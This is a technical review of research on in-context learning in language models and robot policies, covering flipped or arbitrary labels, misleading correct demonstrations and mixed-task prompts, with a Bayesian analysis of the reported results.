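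## Language models given consistently flipped or replaced labels

Consistently flipped labels follow a rule, so the demonstrations agree with each other and define a task that a model could learn. A model would not infer this task from the query alone, because people almost always use words such as "positive" and "negative" in their ordinary sense. When the labels are random, a model does best to ignore them, because they follow no rule.

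The log-odds rule predicts that enough flipped labels will reverse the answer, provided the flipped task has some prior probability.

Researchers also replace the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. This defines a learnable rule too, but the rule does not contradict ordinary usage.

### The scoring rule

Suppose a model labels 90% of reviews correctly after ordinary demonstrations and reverses every answer when the demonstration labels are flipped. Its accuracy on the flipped prompt is then 10% against the true labels and 90% against the flipped ones. A model that ignores the demonstrations would instead score 90% against the true labels and 10% against the flipped ones. Researchers have used both scoring rules, so a low score can mean that a model learned the flipped rule, if it was scored against the true labels, or that it failed to, if it was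 scored against the flipped ones.

A score near 50% under either rule is hard to interpret because the model may be guessing on every review, or it may be applying the normal rule after half of the prompts and the flipped rule after the other half.

The scoring rule also determines whether the prompt meets the shared-task clause, even though the model receives the same text either way. The demonstrations and the query share a task if the experimenter counts flipped answers as correct, but not if the experimenter counts true answers as correct.

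The dominance clause depends on the prior instead. In the earlier film-review example, the prior odds are a million to one, so each flipped review satisfies the clause on its own, even though five together reverse the answer. Each label has a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1, so if the prior odds were lower than that, a single flipped review would make the flipped task dominant and the clause would fail.

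### Flipped labels and model size

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They used the GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex model families from OpenAI, and the PaLM and Flan-PaLM families from Google. The GPT-3 models range from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the PaLM models have 8, 62 or 540 billion. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues assumed their order by size.

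Wei and colleagues used seven datasets, which cover film-review sentiment, financial sentiment, hate speech, duplicate questions, textual entailment, question types, and whether a sentence is subjective or objective. In the flipping test, they flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels and scored the answers against the true labels. They left the question-type dataset out of this test because it has six classes. Prompts had 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 in a two-label task, and the scores come from 100 test examples per dataset.

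The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below 50%, even with every label flipped. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the most capable InstructGPT model in the test, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Flipping every answer would have brought it to 9.7%, so the model followed the new rule most of the time. The lowest average accuracy for a PaLM model was 31%. The largest GPT-3 model fell to chance level but not clearly below it, so Wei and colleagues group it with the small models. They conclude that the ability to override what a model learned about labels in pretraining emerges with scale.

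Results on individual datasets complicate that conclusion. On SUBJ, which contains subjective and objective sentences, accuracy fell in every model, including the small ones. Wei and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The models may have only weakly associated each label with its kind of sentence, so that a few demonstrations could override the association.

The largest GPT-3 model performed at chance on duplicate questions and on RTE, the entailment dataset, even with correct labels. Since it could not apply the normal labels there, its failure to flip its answers is not evidence of how firmly it held to those labels. Wei and colleagues left RTE out for PaLM because the prompts were too long for the context window, so the averages for different model families cover different datasets.

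Smaller models' weaker ability at the normal task could also explain much of the effect of model size. A flipped label is strong evidence against the normal task only if the model can tell what the normal label would have been. Suppose several models start with million-to-one odds in favour of the normal task, but differ in the probability they give each review's true label under that task.

| Probability of the true label under the normal task | Likelihood ratio of one flipped label | Flipped labels needed to reverse the odds |
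|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 17 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 35 |

With 32 demonstrations, the first three models would flip and the last would not, although all four have the same prior. Wei and colleagues find it surprising that large models flip more easily, because large models presumably have stronger priors. But Bayes' rule predicts this result if large models also extract more evidence from each label, which the experiment does not test.

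### Labels replaced by unrelated words

When Wei and colleagues replaced the natural labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On some datasets, only the largest models learned the new labels. On RTE, with eight demonstrations per class, the two smaller PaLM models stayed near chance while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. The largest Codex model exceeded 80% on RTE and on the hate-speech dataset, where the two smaller Codex models performed at chance. On film reviews, question types and financial sentiment, even small models could often score above chance with few demonstrations.

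The choice of words made little difference to the largest Codex model. Numbers, letters and fruit names worked about as well as "foo" and "bar", and reversing an assignment usually did little harm.

Models almost always followed unrelated labels better than flipped ones. The gap was widest for medium-sized models and reached 74 percentage points for text-curie-001 on film reviews. That model could learn a new pairing of reviews with labels from the prompt, so its trouble with flipped labels came from the labels' ordinary meanings.

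Prompt wording that pointed to the familiar task also made it harder for a small model to learn the new labels. When the prompt introduced each example with words such as "Review" and "Sentiment" instead of "Input" and "Output", the smallest Codex model lost accuracy on all three datasets tested, while the largest was hardly affected. In Bayesian terms, these words are evidence for the familiar task, and they have more relative weight when a model gets little evidence from the labels.

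Models that learn to answer "foo" and "bar" still rely on knowledge from pretraining, and mostly learn new labels for distinctions they could already make. Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing words in the reviews and other inputs with other words from the same prompt. Small models' accuracy fell to about chance when a quarter to a half of the words were replaced, and even the largest models seldom beat chance when all of them were.

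A test with numbers comes closer to measuring whether a model can learn a new distinction. Each input was a list of 16 random integers, and the label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. The largest Codex model scored 19 percentage points above random guessing, and the smaller ones no more than 9 points above. Size had no clear effect on PaLM's performance on such problems, so parameter count alone does not explain the difference between the Codex models.

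In all of these tests, each new label consistently stood for one class. Liu's five meaningless labels, by contrast, had no such link to the classes. Liu also tried prompts in which all eight demonstrations were labeled "foo", and four models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. These prompts offer no pairing of labels with classes to learn, but they do define a rule, which is to answer "foo" whatever the input.

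Ordinary labels can define a constant rule too. Liu gave Qwen3-8B prompts in which seven of the eight labels were "cat" and one was "dog", and the model still recognised 42% of dog descriptions. When all eight labels were "cat", it recognised none. Liu interprets this sudden change as a commitment threshold rather than smooth updating. But a Bayesian predictor could change just as suddenly, because one "dog" label is strong evidence against a rule that always gives "cat".

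### The effect of instruction tuning

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning (further training on many tasks phrased as instructions), and the two families otherwise match. Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version. It was worse at following flipped labels, and none of its three sizes scored below chance even when every label was flipped.

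Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn new pairings of inputs and labels, but strengthens its reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more. This fits the training data, in which natural-language labels nearly always have their ordinary meanings. An ideal predictor trained on such data would give flipped tasks a lower prior probability than it did before tuning.

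*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that the model can't rely on what the labels mean. Instruction tuning had weakened the models' ability to follow flipped labels, and symbol tuning restored it, bringing average performance to the level of the original pretrained models or above. The symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels. Since the models already had the relevant knowledge before this training, the most natural explanation is that symbol tuning raised the prior probability of unusual label assignments in general.

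### Flipped labels in long prompts

Kossen and colleagues extended the tests to the longest prompts that the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models could take. They scored the answers against the flipped labels, so a high score meant that the model followed the demonstrations. For the two datasets with more than two classes, they rotated the labels, for example from "world" to "sports" and from "sports" to "business".

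The models learned the flipped rules well enough to beat guessing, but were less certain of their answers than with normal labels. Kossen and colleagues measured certainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and at most about 0.69 for two labels. On film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an entropy 0.52 higher with flipped labels than with normal ones, even at the maximum prompt length. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the difference was 0.17. Entropy had levelled off by then, so a longer prompt would probably not have removed the difference.

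SUBJ is also unusual in Kossen and colleagues' results. The difference in entropy between normal and flipped labels was smaller on SUBJ than on film reviews in all seven models for which they report it. Wei and colleagues tested different models, so the unusual result on SUBJ is probably due to its labels or sentences rather than one model family's training.

Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cannot remove the effect of preferences from pretraining. They dispute both of Wei and colleagues' main findings, that large models can override prior knowledge and that small ones do not change their predictions. On large models, the disagreement is partly about what "override" means. Wei and colleagues looked at the top answer, which does flip, while Kossen and colleagues also require the model to become as certain of the flipped rule as of the normal one. On small models, the findings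 conflict, and Kossen and colleagues' newer models and longer prompts may explain some of the difference.

If the flipped task exactly mirrors the normal one, an ideal predictor that considers only these two tasks would become as certain under flipped labels as under normal ones, because its posterior on the flipped task would approach 1 as flipped demonstrations accumulate. A gap in certainty could remain if the predictor allows some chance that the query is unrelated to the demonstrations. It could also remain if the model identifies the flipped rule but applies it less reliably, since it must work out the sentiment and then give the opposite word.

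Telling the model about the flip did not remove the gap. Kossen and colleagues put an instruction before the demonstrations, for instance that negative means positive and vice versa. On film reviews, this helped LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B when there were few demonstrations, but it had a surprisingly weak effect on Llama 2 70B. With many demonstrations, the instruction no longer helped any of the three models. This suggests that the remaining uncertainty is not simply doubt about which rule the user wants, because the instruction states the rule and the demonstrations follow it.

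With the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", the models learned both possible assignments at about the same speed. They learned them more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones.

### A task that could not have been in the training data

Flipped sentiment might occur somewhere in web text, in jokes or in lists with swapped columns. To make sure the model had not seen the task before, Kossen and colleagues built one from private messages between two of them. The model had to identify who wrote each message. They took the last 151 messages and removed 42 that were mostly links, article summaries, meeting notes or missed-call notices, leaving 58 from one writer and 51 from the other.

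Every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B did better than guessing. Llama 2 models did better with more demonstrations and at larger sizes. This result rules out pure task recognition here. Knowing what the labels mean could not have produced it, because nothing in the training data connected either writer's private style with either label.

The result is weaker evidence against Bayesian theories. Telling two writers apart is a familiar kind of task, and web text contains many conversations in which each speaker has a recognisable style. A prior that covers such conversations would give some probability to this pair of writers too.

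### "Semantic Anchors" and a rate that must be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that small models cannot flip their labels from a few demonstrations. He tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight datasets covering sentiment, entailment, paraphrase, hate speech and news topics. Each prompt had an instruction describing the normal task, followed by one, two, four or eight demonstrations. He swapped the labels in the five datasets that have two labels and rotated them in the three that have three or four.

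The main evidence is the "semantic override rate", which was exactly zero for every model and dataset. Let $y^*(x)$ be the true label of an input, $\phi$ the rule that swaps or rotates the labels, and $f(x)$ the model's answer. The rate is

$$P\big[f(x) = y^*(x) \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = \phi(y^*(x))\big].$$

An answer counts only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can do this, because the swap and the rotations change every label. The rate would be zero whether a model followed the flipped rule perfectly, ignored the demonstrations, or answered at random. The reported zero therefore follows from the definition and is not evidence about the models.

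Krishna Kumar also describes the rate as the share of answers that are correct under the flipped rule, but the paper reports that share separately as "prompt alignment". For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with eight demonstrations, prompt alignment was 52.6% on the SST-2 film reviews, and accuracy against the true labels was 47.4%. With two labels and unusable answers excluded, every scored answer satisfies one rule or the other, so the two figures must add up to 100%. The claim that the model's outputs satisfy neither rule therefore cannot be right for such a task.

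The ordinary accuracy figures are more useful. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 against the true labels, so lower values in the flipped columns mean the model followed the demonstrations more often.

| Model | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
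| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

The base Llama model gave the flipped label for 62.6% of the reviews after eight demonstrations. Across SST-2 and a second film-review dataset, IMDB, most answers followed the flipped rule in 5 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. On SST-2, accuracy was still falling in all eight models between four demonstrations and eight, the most tested. These results contradict the claim that small models cannot follow flipped labels.

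The results for rotated labels better support Krishna Kumar's view. On news topics, which have four labels, the instruction-tuned Llama model gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the rotated label 20.8% of the time, and one of the other two labels 35.3% of the time. The demonstrations weakened the normal rule without teaching the new one. However, eight demonstrations contain only about two examples per topic, and the model has to learn four label changes instead of one swap.

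The results for the two Llama 3.1 8B models fit the finding about instruction tuning. With eight flipped demonstrations, the instruction-tuned model was more accurate against the true labels than the base model on six of the eight datasets.

Krishna Kumar also argues that correct demonstrations only refine what a model would have answered anyway. The results on one of the datasets, QQP, which contains pairs of similar questions, are a counterexample. Correct demonstrations raised the instruction-tuned Llama model's accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%, and only about a third of its correct answers matched its answers without demonstrations.

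### Flipped labels in state-space and hybrid models

Wang, Tse and Zhu tested flipped labels on the seven models of about one billion parameters that they had tested with partly wrong labels. They always replaced a given correct answer with the same wrong option, and changed the test answers in the same way. They used their 16 datasets that require understanding a text, such as hate-speech and sentiment classification.

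All seven models scored higher with flipped demonstrations than with none, and the gain grew with the number of demonstrations. The transformers gained the most. Mamba2 and Zamba2 also gained, although they had gained almost nothing from correct labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that all the models can learn associations absent from their training data.

The measure makes the flipped task look easier to learn than it is. It is the score with demonstrations minus the score without them, and the paper's description suggests that the score without them was also computed against flipped answers. With that scoring, a model that knows the normal task starts very low. If it gets about 80% of two-label questions right under the normal labels, it starts at 20%. If the demonstrations merely confuse it into guessing, it rises to 50%, a gain of 30 percentage points without learning the flipped rule.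 Normal demonstrations leave such a model much less room for improvement, which could explain why Mamba2 and Zamba2 gained only from flipped ones.

Flipped labels affect all three kinds of model in this test, but the gain alone does not show that each one learned the new mapping. The base Llama model's 37.4% on film reviews is stronger evidence of flipping, because its accuracy fell from far above 50% to well below it.

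### The number of demonstrations and the prior

Even instruction-tuned models of moderate size adopt flipped labels when given enough demonstrations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' behavior changes with the number of demonstrations. Most of its prompts had up to 128 questions and answers that expressed an unusual personality, such as psychopathic or nihilistic. It also tested sentiment classification of financial news with the three labels permuted.

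They describe a model's answers with a version of the log-odds rule. If $c$ is the unusual behaviour and $c'$ its absence, then after $N$ consistent demonstrations

$$\log\frac{q(c \mid P)}{q(c' \mid P)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log prior odds, which is negative for an unlikely behaviour, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. For independent demonstrations, an ideal predictor would have $\alpha = 0$, so that each one counts equally. A positive $\alpha$ means that later demonstrations add less than earlier ones. The odds are even when

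$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The full model has one more term, for changes that Bigelow and colleagues made to the language models' internal activity, which they interpret as changes to the prior. They fitted the full model's four constants, then used it to predict results they had held back. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 on the personality questions and 0.96 on the flipped sentiment labels. The flipped labels took substantially more demonstrations to adopt than the personalities did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model adopted the personalities after a few examples, while smaller models often needed more.

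$N^*$ depends only on the ratio of the prior to the strength of the evidence, and on how quickly the evidence fades. With $\alpha = 0$, prior odds of a million to one and a likelihood ratio of 19 give an $N^*$ of about 4.7, and so do prior odds of 6.7 to one and a likelihood ratio of 1.5. We therefore can't infer from $N^*$ alone that a behaviour that takes many demonstrations has a low prior, or that the larger model had a weaker prior against the unusual personalities.

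On film reviews, the base Llama model's answers went from mostly normal to mostly flipped somewhere between four and eight demonstrations. If each flipped label favoured the flipped task by 11.5 to 1 (a 92% probability for the true label under the normal task), the prior odds against the flipped task were between about 17,000 and 300 million to one. If the ratio was only 2 to 1, they were between 16 and 256 to one. A positive $\alpha$ also changes the conversion between the number of demonstrations and the prior odds. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, doubling the log prior odds quadruples the number of demonstrations needed.

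One also cannot infer the prior from the answers a model gives without demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability of the unusual answer as the probability of the unusual behaviour, which is reasonable if normal behaviour almost never produces that answer. With flipped labels, however, a model doing the normal task can also give the wrong label by mistake. In the film-review example, the predictor gives the wrong label a probability of 0.05 before it sees any demonstrations. Treating that probability as the prior would put the odds against the flipped task at 19 to one, when they are actually a million to one.

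Comparing opposite rules within one model gives better information about the prior. Normal and flipped labels use the same words and the same reviews, and each label favours the rule that produced it by the same ratio, so a difference in learning speed should come mainly from the prior. Kossen and colleagues found a large difference for "positive" and "negative" but almost none between the two assignments of "A" and "B", which suggests that the models' prior gave those two assignments about equal probability. Some of the large difference may instead reflect the extra difficulty of applying a reversed rule, which would slow the model down whatever the rule's prior probability.

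## Correct demonstrations that mislead, and prompts that mix tasks

Demonstrations with correct labels can still fail to identify the intended task. The prompt "Japan: Tokyo, France: Paris, USA: ?" fits both capitals and largest cities, so the probability of the largest-city task stays at its prior value, which was 0.2 in the earlier example.

Suppose each task produces its own answer 95% of the time and the other task's answer 2% of the time. Then "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" each favour the largest-city task by 47.5 to 1, and together they raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.998. A demonstration is correct if it fits the intended task, but how strongly it supports that task also depends on how likely the rival tasks are to produce the same answer.

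### Ambiguous and identifying demonstrations

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* measures the difference on two tasks, naming a country's sport and naming a person who represents a company, such as its founder. Each task has a pool of ten ambiguous demonstrations and another of ten identifying ones, and both pools are tested on the same questions. In the sport task, an identifying demonstration pairs a country with a distinctive national or traditional sport, while an ambiguous one pairs it with a sport that has some link to the country but fits several rules. The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters.

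| Task and model | Pool | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 30B | Ambiguous | 12.2% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Sport, 30B | Identifying | 17.6% | 41.0% | 55.9% |
| Sport, 235B | Ambiguous | 26.5% | 26.7% | 20.2% |
| Sport, 235B | Identifying | 42.1% | 54.2% | 60.2% |
| Person, 30B | Ambiguous | 73.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Person, 30B | Identifying | 90.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
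| Person, 235B | Ambiguous | 71.3% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Person, 235B | Identifying | 94.0% | 93.1% | 84.5% |

The sport results are close to what the log-odds rule predicts. Accuracy rises with the number of identifying demonstrations because each adds evidence, while ambiguous ones add little however many there are. The gap between the pools widens with more demonstrations only in the sport task, although the paper describes this as the general pattern. In the person task, the gap stays about the same or shrinks slightly, perhaps because the models already guess the intended rule most of the time.

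The evidence account does not explain why the larger model got worse at naming people as the prompt grew, even with identifying demonstrations. The pools are small and contain different countries and companies, so a few unusually helpful examples could produce part of the difference. The modular arithmetic experiment is a cleaner test because the ambiguity of each input is known exactly, and it supports the same conclusion.

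### Correct labels on altered inputs

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited the inputs of demonstrations but kept every label correct. In their sentiment test, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is labeled "positive", and the edited version, which begins "I can't say", is labeled "negative". Each prompt had 32 demonstrations from SST-2, each of which repeated an instruction to do sentiment analysis. They replaced between 25% and 100% of the demonstrations, chosen at random, with edited versions and averaged the results over 100 runs. They did not edit the test sentences.

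As a control, they replaced the same share of inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". The table gives accuracy for 7 of the 15 models.

| Model | No demonstrations | 0% edited | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
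| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Most models lost little accuracy until more than half of the demonstrations were edited. With all 32 edited, Llama 2 7B did far worse than with no demonstrations. Neutral facts lowered accuracy less, so the loss of useful examples cannot explain the whole drop caused by the edited demonstrations.

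Qiu and colleagues also tested logic puzzles and maths word problems. They added distracting facts to the puzzles, shuffled the puzzles' premises, and added irrelevant numbers to the maths problems, but kept the worked reasoning and answers in the demonstrations the same. On the hardest puzzles, with all eight demonstrations altered, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its score without demonstrations. On the complex maths problems, altering all 16 demonstrations cut the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 50.5% to 28.2% but did not reduce the accuracy of the 13B and 70B versions.

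Their explanation is that the edits shift the evidence in the prompt. A model infers more than the task from its demonstrations, including what kind of input to expect and which features matter. Let $w_i$ be the weight that the model gives to demonstration $i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $I$ be the set of edited demonstrations. The effective share of edited evidence is

$$m = \sum_{i \in I} w_i.$$

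If all the weights are equal, $m$ is the fraction of demonstrations that are edited. Qiu and colleagues define a demonstration's utility as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it. If the error rate on ordinary sentences increases with $m$, an edited demonstration has negative utility for those sentences even though its label is correct.

The same reasoning implies that edited demonstrations should help with edited test sentences, and they usually did. On such sentences, accuracy rose from 48.0% with ordinary demonstrations to 88.7% with edited ones for Llama 2 7B, and from 37.3% to 99.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. Llama 2 7B scored 93.6% on these sentences without demonstrations, so ordinary correct demonstrations had also greatly reduced its accuracy. But edited demonstrations lowered accuracy for two of the smallest models, from 46.1% to 28.8% for Gemma 4 2B and from 39.2%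 to 15.8% for Qwen3.5 2B. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate the weights $w_i$, so their formula is compatible with a loss of almost any size but does not predict one.

### Ambiguity or poor inference

If sentiment classification counts as one task, these prompts probably satisfy both clauses of the task-consistency assumption. One rule produces every label, and the repeated instruction makes that rule the most probable one for each demonstration and for the query. On this reading, the models make inference errors even though the assumption holds.

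The prompts look less consistent when tasks are divided more finely. For example, a rule that reverses the sentiment of the evaluative word labels "I can't say that this film is wonderful" as negative, as ordinary sentiment classification does. If every demonstration contains a negation like this, the labels fit both rules, just as Tokyo and Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city". Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may learn the reversal as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary sentences.

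This ambiguity could explain some of the loss when all the demonstrations are edited, but not the loss when 75% are. In that case, eight of the 32 demonstrations are ordinary sentences, on which the two rules give opposite labels. If each rule gives its own label 95% of the time, each ordinary sentence favours the normal rule by 19 to 1, and the eight together favour it by about 17 billion to 1. An ideal predictor would make almost no extra mistakes, but Llama 2 7B got about a fifth of the test sentences wrong.

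Scores also depend on where the edited demonstrations appear, which is further evidence of poor inference because the prompt contains the same information in either order. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9% when they were in random positions and 58.1% when they came last, next to the query. Llama 3.1 8B instead did worse when the edited demonstrations came first, scoring 85.2%, compared with 92.8% when they came last.

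The maths result is hard to explain by ambiguity, because adding irrelevant numbers to a problem does not suggest another task, especially when the worked solution ignores them. The larger Llama 2 models handled the same prompts, so the small model most likely could not make good use of the longer, messier demonstrations. Larger models' success in the sentiment test is less informative, because they might have a stronger prior for the ordinary reading.

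### Several tasks in one prompt

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B prompts that mixed demonstrations of three or four tasks in random order, with 20 demonstrations of each task. They tested four settings. In the first, the tasks were to add two numbers and give the sum in digits or in English, French or Spanish words. In the second, the tasks were to give a country's capital, its continent or its name in upper case. In the third, they were to copy one of two numbers or add them, and in the fourth, to give the first or last letter of a word in lower or upper case. The researchers used 100 prompts per setting and measured the probability of each task's correct answer.

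In every setting, each model assigned substantial probability to the answers of at least two tasks, which Xiong and colleagues call task superposition. For "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B assigned a probability of 0.52 to the sum in digits and 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22 to the sum in the three languages. The KL divergence from an equal split (0.25 each) is about 0.18, compared with 1.39 for a model that puts all its probability on one task.

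The shares were often uneven. GPT-3.5 strongly favored capitals over the other two country tasks, and no model gave much probability to the last letter of a word.

Xiong and colleagues describe the output with the same weighted average over tasks as the Bayesian theories, but assuming that all demonstrations share a task affects the weights. If one task must account for all 80 demonstrations in the addition prompt, small differences in how well the tasks fit each demonstration multiply. Suppose one task gives each of the 60 demonstrations from other tasks a probability 10% higher, on average, than a second task gives each of its own 60 mismatches. The first task would then be favored by about 300 to 1. Usually, one task would get nearly all the probability, and which one would depend on these small differences.

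Equal numbers of demonstrations from each task are still a weak test of the theories, because the evidence for different tasks could cancel. Unequal numbers are a better test. Suppose that 12 of 20 demonstrations come from task A and 8 from task B, and that each favours its own task by a likelihood ratio of 19. A predictor that assumes a shared task would favour A by 130,000 to 1, while one that allows each line to have its own task, drawn in the same proportions, would give A a probability of about 0.6. Jiang's general model, in which every message has its own intention, permits the second kind of prediction.

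Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2, with 86 million parameters, on eight tasks, each of which required outputting the character at a fixed position in an eight-character string. Every training prompt had demonstrations of only one task. When they then mixed demonstrations of the second and sixth tasks in varying proportions, the network's output probabilities roughly followed the mixture. With equal numbers of demonstrations from the two tasks, each task's answer had a probability of about 0.5. A network trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9 behaved similarly.

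An exact Bayesian predictor would not do this. The training tasks have no errors and the characters in each string are all different, so no single task can produce a mixed prompt. Every task therefore has zero likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives no answer. A predictor that allows occasional errors should put almost all its probability on the majority task. So the training data did not determine how the network would handle mixed prompts, and the network generalised by something closer to counting demonstrations than to multiplying likelihood ratios. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can implement such a rule by averaging markers that show which task each demonstration matches, but they do not prove that training finds the required weights.

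Larger language models also followed the mixture more closely. Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on prompts of 60 demonstrations that mixed six operations on a number, such as doubling and squaring it. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed close to the mixture when the tasks were more evenly represented, and also when half of the demonstrations came from one task and a tenth from each of the others. In the latter case, a shared-task predictor would have chosen the majority task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) suggests a mechanism based on its finding that task signals from separate demonstrations combine almost linearly in certain attention heads.

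Task superposition rarely lasts through a full answer, because the model usually continues with one task after the first token. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse and regard it as a limitation, but an ideal predictor would do the same, since the first token is evidence about the query's task. After "ciento", for example, the rest of the sum is almost certainly in Spanish. A user who samples an answer to a mixed prompt may therefore get a fluent, correct answer to a task they did not intend, with nothing in it to show that the model also gave probability to other tasks.

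### Demonstrations borrowed from another task

When every demonstration comes from a task other than the intended one, the effect depends on what the two tasks have in common. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives language models worked examples from a different subject area. These examples sometimes help, and are more likely to help once their number passes a threshold. The paper attributes the gains to the examples' reasoning structure rather than their subject matter. Problems in two subjects can require the same steps, so a demonstration from one can be evidence about how to solve problems in the other.

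*Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) tests robot policies, networks that turn camera images into movements and receive demonstrations as context, much as a language model does. It compares 20 demonstrations of the robot's own task with 20 from a different task. On eight held-out tasks, the swap reduced success from 26.2% to 0.6% over 160 paired trials. In 41 pairs, only the robot with matching demonstrations succeeded, and in no pair did only the robot with mismatched demonstrations succeed. On 12 tasks that the paper calls "primed", success fell from 87.9% to 1.7%.

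*When Does Retrieval Help?* (2026) instead uses software that looks up demonstrations for the current situation. When the task was to turn on a stove, the software kept choosing demonstrations of a longer task, turning on the stove and putting a frying pan on it, and the robot succeeded every time. Two other tasks were to put a bowl in a cabinet drawer and to put it on top of the cabinet. For each, the software mostly chose demonstrations of the other, and the paper shows successful runs of both.

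*Similar Is Not Useful* paired tasks by a fixed rotation, without matching them, so most of its borrowed demonstrations probably showed few of the movements the robot needed. The stove demonstrations, in contrast, contained the whole intended task. The shared-task clause does not distinguish these cases, but for the answer to be right, the tasks need to agree only on what the query requires. For example, if the query is "Italy", naming the capital and naming the largest city both give "Rome".

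### A demonstration that contradicts the instruction

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what a two-armed robot does when a demonstration conflicts with a written instruction in *Any2Act*. The robot received the instruction and one demonstration, which in the conflicting condition showed, for example, a different object or a different order of steps. Ren and colleagues ran 50 trials per task in each condition and scored them against the instruction.

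| Instructed task | Success, matching demonstration | Success, conflicting demonstration | Instructed order kept, conflicting demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a tissue box | 78% | 14% | 100% |
| Pick up a crisp canister | 66% | 42% | 80% |
| Put an apple, a pumpkin and a gourd in a pot | 86% | 24% | 14% |
| Put a vase and a cup in a storage box | 74% | 40% | 32% |
| Move books into a box | 52% | 8% | 22% |
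| Pour water | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| Average | 67.3% | 23.7% | 43.3% |

With matching demonstrations, the robot kept the instructed order in 96.3% of trials. Ren and colleagues conclude that it follows the demonstration, and not only the instruction or cues from the scene. A separate test on recorded data supports this conclusion. Replacing a demonstration of the right task with one of another task increased the average error in predicted arm movements by 59%, while switching between demonstrations of the same task made little difference.

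The trial results do not show how often the robot completed the demonstrated task, so it may have failed some trials without following the demonstration. The trials also had no condition without a demonstration, so they cannot show whether a conflicting demonstration is worse than none.

In Tong and colleagues' theory, overcoming a misleading instruction takes many demonstrations. Ren and colleagues' robot received only one, so the number of demonstrations cannot explain why that one had so much influence.

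Training probably can. Ren and colleagues trained on pairs of recordings of the same task, with one as the demonstration and the other as the behaviour to learn. They also left out the instruction in a fifth of the training samples so that the robot would rely mainly on the demonstration. The demonstration always matches the intended task in this data, so an ideal predictor would learn to trust it completely. To learn when to discount a demonstration, the robot would probably need training examples in which the demonstration is wrong and the instruction is right.

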